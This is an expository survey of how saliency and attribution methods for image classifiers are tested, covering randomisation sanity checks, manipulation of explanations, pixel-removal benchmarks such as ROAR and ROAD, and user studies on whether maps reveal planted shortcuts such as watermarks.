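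*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the technique to models that connect pictures with text. A monosemantic feature responds to one kind of thing, unlike the unit for cats, foxes and cars. The paper scores how monosemantic a feature is by using a separate image encoder to measure the similarity of the images that activate it, and reports that the score did very well in a user study. Its benchmark contains people's preferences for 1,000 pairs of neurons, with scores from two encoders, so researchers can test alternative measures on the same data.

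The approach does not reduce the classifier's accuracy and needs no list of concepts, which are clear advantages over the training methods. But the benchmark represents each neuron by the 16 images that activate it most. If people judged the neurons from those images alone, their preferences cover only the strongest activations, where ordinary units also look clearest. In that case, the features would still have to pass the harder version of the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. An autoencoder also rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so its features describe an approximation of the layer.

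A feature can be easy to interpret without affecting the predicted label. Fel divides concept-based explanation into two steps. The first finds concepts through a form of dictionary learning, which represents each activation as a combination of a few learned entries. The second estimates how much each concept matters to the prediction. His CRAFT method extracts the concepts automatically and then estimates their importance. He shows that such methods implicitly use attribution in the second step, applied to concepts instead of pixels, so they still depend on the attribution method being faithful.

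## Tests of whether saliency maps follow the model, from 2018

Researchers have no record of which pixels a network used, so they test its saliency maps indirectly. If they destroy what the network has learned, the maps should change. If they make a change that doesn't affect the network's predictions, the maps arguably should stay the same. Hiding the pixels that a map ranks highest should lower the class score.

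### Scrambling the weights and the labels

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a photograph without using any model, and its output looks a lot like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, wanted to find out which attribution methods are little more than edge detectors. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the map of a photograph with the trained network.
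2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue downwards, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random.
4. At every stage, compare the new map with the original, using rank correlation and SSIM (structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look).

A second test compared the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It can only guess on new images, because it has learned no real relationship between pictures and labels.

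The first test used Inception v3, a large network for photographs, and both tests used smaller networks for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing. Gradient × input, one of the methods tested, multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more fragmented |
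| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still scored as positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | – |

The outlines in the third row come from multiplying the gradient by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 even if the gradient is random. Only the digit's pixels can get a nonzero score, so the absolute values of the scores trace the digit. A viewer could easily take such a map for a sensible explanation from a working network.

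Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear in the gradient of a simple network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which ReLUs around it are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too, but the pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge visible on the map. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

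Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On photographs, its SSIM scores and those of guided backpropagation both stayed high, so the two methods looked about equally insensitive by that measure.

### Objections to the randomisation test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that when the maps of a trained network and a random network match, the reason may be the task rather than the attribution method. In a picture that contains only a digit, for example, a faithful map of the trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds most strongly there. They therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should rely on different parts of the picture.

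In one task, a network was trained to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. Guided backpropagation's map of an intact digit was now clearly different from the random network's. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. The trained network's accuracy was about 77%. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but both photographs for a random one.

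This disproves the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether, although the evidence consists of example maps. On ordinary photographs, which is where people use it, the method still produced almost the same map for a trained and a random network. The espresso result is also surprising because guided backpropagation highlighted both animals in Selvaraju and colleagues' cat-and-dog photograph, whichever class it was explaining. Perhaps its maps reflect what the whole network responds to. The espresso network had learned to ignore baboons, while a network with classes for both cats and dogs has to respond to both.

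Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that the randomisation test conflicts with another test. In 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation had scored poorly under randomisation, but on this test they did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

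They give two explanations, and one concerns the measurement. For patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{2ab + \epsilon_1}{a^2 + b^2 + \epsilon_1} \times \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + \epsilon_2}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + \epsilon_2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average values of the two patches, cov is their covariance, var is a variance, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are small constants. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the second fraction. A method that produces pure static would therefore get an almost perfect result. Input gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do well.

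The other explanation is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. If the intact lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark on a faithful map. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and each gets a random weight from the same normal distribution with mean zero. When the strong unit's contribution is positive, the weak unit's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In a ResNet-34, which has connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer left the 1,000 logits clearly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map of that network shouldn't change much.

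These arguments are weaker once the whole network is random, and guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then. Binder and several co-authors also helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, so they have a stake in the matter. But the point about noise is hard to dispute. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

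Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test than it can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new vision transformer and took the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Random noise would also have passed, so this conclusion needs other evidence.

### Changes that leave the prediction alone

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, approached the problem from the opposite direction, with a change that should have no effect on the map. They add the same constant image $m$ to every input $x$ and adjust the biases in the first layer to compensate. For a filter with weights $w$ and bias $b$,

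$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

Every later activation, the prediction and the input gradient stay the same. Gradient × input does change, because the shift adds the gradient times $m$ to each pixel's score. A black pixel with a gradient of 2 scores 0 before the shift and 0.6 after a shift of 0.3. Since $m$ can be any picture, someone could choose it to put misleading marks on the map.

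Integrated gradients fails the test if the baseline stays at zero, but passes if the baseline also shifts by $m$. The second version seems fairer, because if the program now stores black as 0.3, a baseline of 0 is darker than black. So the test mostly detects carelessly chosen baselines, although it's also useful for showing that a map can depend on how a program stores its pixels.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered the photograph instead. They searched for tiny changes that alter the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label, and found them for several methods, including the input gradient and integrated gradients. Similarly, in the earlier one-pixel example of a noisy gradient, moving from $x = 0$ to $x \approx 0.031$ changes the slope from 6 to −4, although the score rises by only 0.031.

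Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, and chose the map they wanted in advance. With $h(x)$ for the map of image $x$, $f(x)$ for the network's output and $h^*$ for the target map, they searched for an altered image $x'$ that makes

$$\|h(x') - h^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

as small as possible. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, with its weight $\gamma$, keeps the output where it was. They attribute the weakness to curvature, meaning how sharply the slope of the network's output changes from one image to the next. Replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the maps made them harder to manipulate.

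The gradient map of an altered photograph can be perfectly accurate, because the alteration changes the gradient itself. The instability comes partly from the network, and adversarial training can make its gradients steadier. But an auditor can't rely on a map that someone else can change without visibly altering the photograph or changing its label.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the network can also be the source of a misleading map, without any tampering with the photograph. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probability of class $c$ becomes

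$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

so all the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of the new logit is

$$\nabla(S_c + g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

and $\nabla g$ now appears in the map of every class. In the horse example, if $g$ happens to equal 5 for this photograph, the logits of 8, 6 and 3 become 13, 11 and 8, and the horse probability is still 87.6%. If $g(x) = \sum_i v_i x_i$, its gradient is the picture $v$. Someone could choose a $v$ that looks like a teapot and make it strong enough to dominate every gradient map, and the network would go on classifying exactly as before.

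This can happen even if the developer is honest. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every choice of $g$ and doesn't tie the gradient of a logit to the evidence that separates the classes. The argument doesn't establish how large $\nabla g$ is in an ordinary network. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that input gradients in real networks have recognisable structure because the logits also happen to capture what images of each class tend to look like.

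The problem affects other methods that explain logits. Integrated gradients simply adds its attribution of $g$ to the map, and completeness offers no protection because the logit itself has changed. One can avoid the problem by explaining probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient does not change Wang and Wang's contrastive maps, because the first term adds $\nabla g$ and the second subtracts it, since the probabilities sum to 1. However, these maps show something different from an ordinary map.

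### Deletion and insertion

A map can depend on the trained weights, stay steady under small changes and still rank the wrong pixels highest. To check the ranking, researchers hide pixels and measure how the class probability changes. The deletion score starts with the whole photograph, removes regions from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and averages the probability across the steps. Suppose the probability of "horse" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as each quarter of the photograph is removed, for an average of 0.27. A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, with an average of 0.52. A lower deletion score is therefore better. The insertion score starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a higher score is better. The RISE paper popularised both scores.

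The weak point of removing pixels is the choice of what replaces them. As Sundararajan and colleagues had warned, the class probability might fall only because the altered picture is unlike the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. This reduced the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs still reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels contained plenty of information that the original network couldn't use.

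### Removing pixels and retraining

The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark replaces the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image. For each percentage, it trains a new network on the altered images and measures accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better method, and removing random pixels provides the comparison.

A small artificial dataset shows why retraining helps. Only four of its 16 inputs were informative, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked those four last. When inputs were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

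On three collections of photographs, the best-known methods (the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than an edge filter. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random. One squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

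The finding that the three basic methods did worse than random depends partly on how one ranks the pixels. A signed ranking puts pixels with strongly negative scores last, although the network may use them as evidence against the class. Squaring the scores moves these pixels to the top. With this change alone, the three methods did slightly better than random, which is still only weak support for their maps.

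ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the maps. For the watermark classifier, a faithful map highlights the watermark, which ROAR then removes from every picture. The new network can learn what horses look like and remain accurate, so the faithful map scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant information can hide the effect of removal, which is partly why they test several levels of removal. But this only helps if the method eventually removes all the redundant cues.

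The benchmark also requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels with three training runs each, 120 runs in total, and had to use the small images of CIFAR-10 instead of ordinary photographs.

### ROAD and the advantage of blurry maps

Retraining introduces another error, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues addressed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). The new network can learn from the shape of the mask. If ROAR covers the watermark with a uniform patch, a patch in that corner predicts "horse" just as well as the watermark did, so the mask still carries information about the label.

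ROAD (remove and debias) instead fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to detect. With this filling, the ranking of eight attribution methods was nearly the same whether or not the model was retrained. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. ROAD therefore ranks the methods much as the corrected retraining test does, with far less computation because it needs no retraining. This agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

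In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They blurred finished saliency maps without using the photograph or the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, so it shouldn't improve a map's score on a measure of faithfulness. They compared the original and blurred versions of nine kinds of map, including two that don't depend on the network, on three datasets and at three levels of removal. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78, though some of the improvements were small.

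Results from two kinds of random removal suggest why. When photographs of birds were missing a random half of their pixels, chosen one by one, a retrained network was still right 71% of the time, but it was right only 28% of the time when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours with nearly the same colour, while a rectangle can cover the bird's whole head. Blurring a map joins its scattered pixels into compact areas, and removing those areas destroys more information wherever they are.

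*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already encountered this effect. Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. The same bias may have contributed to the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues remarked that both seemed to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its score, but don't advise abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

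### Four ways of hiding a patch

The choice of filling can matter more than the choice of attribution method. The breast MRI study of September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, repeated its deletion test with four ways of hiding a patch from a vision transformer. Three replaced the patch with a uniform intensity. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the rest of the network from attending to that patch, so nothing has to take its place. These are deletion scores for some of the rankings, and lower is better:

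| Ranking | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, with overlapping confidence intervals, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The "black" value lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, so these patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the best methods' lead over random grew to 0.176. Testing with black patches alone might have made all of these maps seem nearly worthless.

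Attention masking is the most sensible of the four because it adds nothing foreign to the image, but convolutional networks have no attention to mask. A clearer separation between saliency methods also doesn't prove that they are ranked correctly. The study covers one task and one network, with 116 test scans. It reports two different scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for one version of GMAR in what appears to be the same test.

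The classifier was only 57% accurate overall and found only 53% of the malignant cases. The researchers argue that an explanation should be faithful to a model however well the model performs. This follows from the definition of faithfulness, but a weak classifier may depend on a scattered mixture of cues, so the methods that explain it best could differ from those that best explain a stronger one.

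### Disagreement between the scores

Even with attention masking, the top two methods in the MRI study, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, ranked differently depending on the score. They tied on deletion. Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better), and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). These differences are small and may be due to chance.

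*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found larger conflicts between measures for segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole image. It compared three basic methods and a combination of two of them, and each basic method did best on a different measure. Hiding regions one at a time and recording the effect gave the best deletion scores, which is unsurprising because the method and the score do almost the same thing. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gave the steadiest maps under small changes to the image. Averaging the gradients first, as Grad-CAM does, gave the best insertion scores, perhaps because insertion favours broad maps.

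This matters more because the methods often produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A developer who picks a method by its deletion score may therefore show users a quite different map from one who picks by stability. The scores can't be used to tell which map is right, because nobody knows which cues these networks use. This is one reason other researchers have planted shortcuts in the training data, so that they know at least one cue the network relies on.

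## Whether saliency maps help people predict a model or find its shortcuts, from 2020

Saliency maps got their reputation for exposing shortcuts from two early cases, in which one classifier relied on snow and another on a copyright notice. Both cases were convincing, partly because the researchers had planted the cue or could test it by editing photographs. Since 2020, several groups have studied how well maps help people who don't know which cue to look for.

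### Snow and a source tag

In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students answered the same questions before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

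| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Hearing the same question again may have led some students to re-examine the two mistakes. Snow is also an easy cue to recognize on a map, since it fills a distinct region and is easy to name.

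The horse classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined had learned its shortcut by accident. It was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local image statistics, trained on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner of a horse picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and nobody had noticed. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the photographs came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. The same classifier recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails.

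Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag had little effect on a neural network trained on the same collection, and that network's map highlighted the horse and rider. Other networks may still rely on such marks. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a VGG16 network on this collection and found high relevance on a watermark. It used a version of relevance propagation that produces a range of maps to reflect uncertainty about the network, and the watermark stood out even at the 5th percentile, the level that 95% of the maps exceed.

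### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in a network's training data and compared 15 attribution methods. They pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network to tell birds from dogs. The network gave the matching animal label to 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

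An ideal map of this network would mark the whole background and leave out the animal. On SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this ideal. VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, which had done very well when researchers removed pixels and retrained, scored below 0.1. All the methods scored higher, from 0.78 to 0.98, against a second ideal map, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene. That comparison is rather generous, because it partly measures whether a method's maps are consistent with each other.

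The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
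| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People rejected the classifier with wrong labels because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They also relied on the predictions when a classifier's top layer had random weights or when the images showed breeds absent from its training data. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people mainly judge a classifier by its predictions, even when they have saliency maps.

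The result for the shortcut is more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. Most testers of the background classifier said that the map had not highlighted the part they expected, and the classifier's median rating was two points lower than the normal classifier's with two of the three methods. Still, the ratings varied widely, and some people recommended the background classifier. The predictions may also have been unusually easy to check because they were of dog breeds, whereas a tester who couldn't read an X-ray would have had to rely on the map alone.

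### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

An engineer checking a hospital's classifier doesn't know in advance whether to look for a tag, a scanner artefact or something else. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

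To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the shortcut's class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared maps using structural similarity (SSIM). The scores below are for hand X-rays with a tag as the shortcut, where the task was to estimate the patient's stage of bone development. The ideal map marks only the tag.

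| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network relies on it (first row), but they highlight it nearly as much when the network ignores it (second row). With the plain gradient on dog photographs, the normal model's maps were even closer to the ideal map than the shortcut model's were (0.76 against 0.71). Someone who sees the tag highlighted can therefore conclude little about the network. No method reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even to someone who knew about that shortcut.

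The third row shows the case where an engineer has only untagged images. A high score is bad here because it means the faulty network's maps look normal. Guided backpropagation clearly has this problem. The other three methods score low, but that doesn't make them useful. Gradient maps are noisy, so two separately trained networks would probably produce different maps even if neither was faulty, and an engineer usually has only one network to look at.

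A study with 200 people tested the question more directly. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told about possible shortcuts and others weren't, and they rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and a method that lists the most influential training images. The median ratings for the shortcut model were:

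| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Each kind of explanation made people slightly more doubtful, but those who didn't know about shortcuts never clearly rejected the faulty classifier. People who did know rejected it only when they were shown TCAV explanations. This may be because TCAV gives a score for a named concept, such as "stripes", whereas viewers of a saliency map have to decide for themselves what a bright patch means. However, TCAV can test only concepts someone has thought of.

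*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all kinds of explanation reveal unknown shortcuts, and according to its subtitle, some of them "may be effective". Even if some maps contain the necessary information, a person still has to notice it, and most people in the 200-person study did not.

### Watermarks that predict nothing

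The false alarms raise a doubt about the horse case. The map may have highlighted the source tag because tags are conspicuous, and it may have been partly luck that the classifier also relied on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

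They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. Each score below is the probability that a network correctly ranks a random picture of one animal against a random picture of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
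| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, and their performance dropped when the watermark stopped predicting the label. To see whether maps revealed the difference, Clark and colleagues computed

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average importance inside the watermark area}}{\text{average importance over the whole image}}$$

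for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a related method that estimates Shapley values), deconvolution and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, however the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training explained only 2% or 3%. A simple edge filter also gave the watermark area extra weight.

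The results also depended on how brightness was encoded. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 0 for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. This would follow from its formula if the baseline is zero, since the watermark's bright pixels now have values closer to zero. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still gave the area more importance with the watermark.

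A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and changed the brightness of whole images. All the methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of what the network had learned about brightness.

Clark and colleagues go a bit too far in concluding that the maps mostly reflect the test image and hardly reflect the model. They judge the maps by whether the highlighted features carry information about the label, which is different from whether the maps are faithful to the model. A network trained on images with uninformative watermarks may still process them, for instance to subtract them from the fur underneath, and a faithful map would show this. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse on images that had them, so the watermarks affected their output. The study took absolute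 values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class, and it didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion. The horse case also contains a counterexample, since the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider even though the tag was visible in the picture.

However, the maps barely distinguished useful watermarks from useless ones, which is the important comparison for someone looking for shortcuts. A bright watermark on one of these maps is weak evidence of a shortcut, but it is a reason to test for one by editing the photograph and running the classifier again.

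### Shortcuts missing from the picture

A classifier that relies on a shortcut can also fail when the shortcut is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep but not of cows. The network learned to use the square, so it often classified sheep without it as cows. They ran Grad-CAM on one of these mistakes, and it mainly highlighted the sheep. A person seeing this map would probably think the network had based its decision on the animal and confused it with a similar one.

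Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, reports the opposite result. He trained a small network on 300 pictures of cats and 300 of cars, with a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner of every car picture. Its accuracy was 98% when the test images had the marker and 63% when they didn't. He then counted how often the brightest point of each map fell within the marker.

| Network | Test images | Input gradient | Grad-CAM |
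|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | With marker | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | With marker | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Without marker | 56% | 92% |

The last row is surprising because the maps peak on a corner that contains nothing unusual. A natural explanation for the input gradient is that painting that corner white would change the score a lot. Grad-CAM's peak is harder to explain because Grad-CAM depends on activations that are present in the network. Birchfield suggests that the network's processing is tied to that location whatever the picture shows. Such a network usually treats every position alike except near the image border, so the marker's place in the corner may have mattered.

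The red square was in a corner too, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Bacha and George used a larger network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and they showed one test image rather than a percentage. Birchfield's experiment is a classroom demonstration with tiny images, in a book that an AI model wrote, according to its preface. It shows that Grad-CAM can reveal a shortcut that is missing from the image, in at least one small network. But the shortcut was known in advance, and someone unaware of it might dismiss a bright spot in an empty corner as noise.

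### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers. In 2020, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation help people do this. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the maps improved people's understanding of the classifier's behaviour but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

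In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger test with three datasets. People studied a classifier's predictions and explanations of them, then had to predict its output for new photographs. Fel writes in his thesis that, with real users, maps were enough to identify a bias in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones.

The difference makes sense because a map shows only which parts of an image the classifier used. If a classifier relies on snow, a viewer who sees snow highlighted can look for it in the next photograph and predict the label. If a classifier distinguishes two birds by the shape of the beak, the map highlights the beak in both cases but doesn't show that its shape matters, so the viewer still can't predict the label. Besides methods for explaining a network, Fel considers training the network to use evidence more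 like a person's.

Adebayo and colleagues report that a large 2021 user study by Nguyen and colleagues found attribution maps no more effective than a much simpler aid, showing people the most similar training images.

People may rely on an explanation even when the prediction is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether visual explanations, including Grad-CAM, help people tell a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. Participants had trouble doing so, and tended to find the explanations convincing whether the prediction was right or wrong. One would expect this if the map for a mistaken prediction also outlines the main object, as it did for the sheep.

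### Chest X-rays and radiologists

In medicine, researchers often check whether a saliency map highlights the diseased area. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from several attribution methods with regions radiologists had marked. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but every method located disease less accurately than a radiologist did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

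Part of this may be due to Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which can't outline a spot 5 pixels wide even if the network relies on nothing else. But the classifier may also use something outside the lesion, and comparing the map with marked regions can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the comparison shows that a doctor shouldn't use the map to locate the disease.

### Auditing a whole dataset

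Looking at maps one at a time takes a lot of work, and a shortcut that affects a few pictures is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the maps of a whole class:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of the class.
2. Run a cluster analysis that puts images with similar maps together. Large gaps in a list of numbers from this analysis, the eigenvalues, suggest that the classifier uses clearly distinct strategies.
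3. Have a person look at each cluster and decide whether its strategy is legitimate.

The analysis found four clusters among the horse pictures. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, and hurdles and other surroundings in another. The remaining two clusters involved the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the better of the two classifiers. The network accepted only square images, so a program had added padding to the borders of non-square ones. On pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue because it continued the sky, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

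The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues suggest that a cluster of maps is not enough to show that a network relies on a shortcut. They searched for the single pattern that accounted for most of the variation among the maps of all their watermarked test images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every attribution method, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. SpRAy would probably have found a watermark cluster in all of these cases. Clark and colleagues recommend re-examining procedures that use such maps, including those for removing shortcuts from a model.

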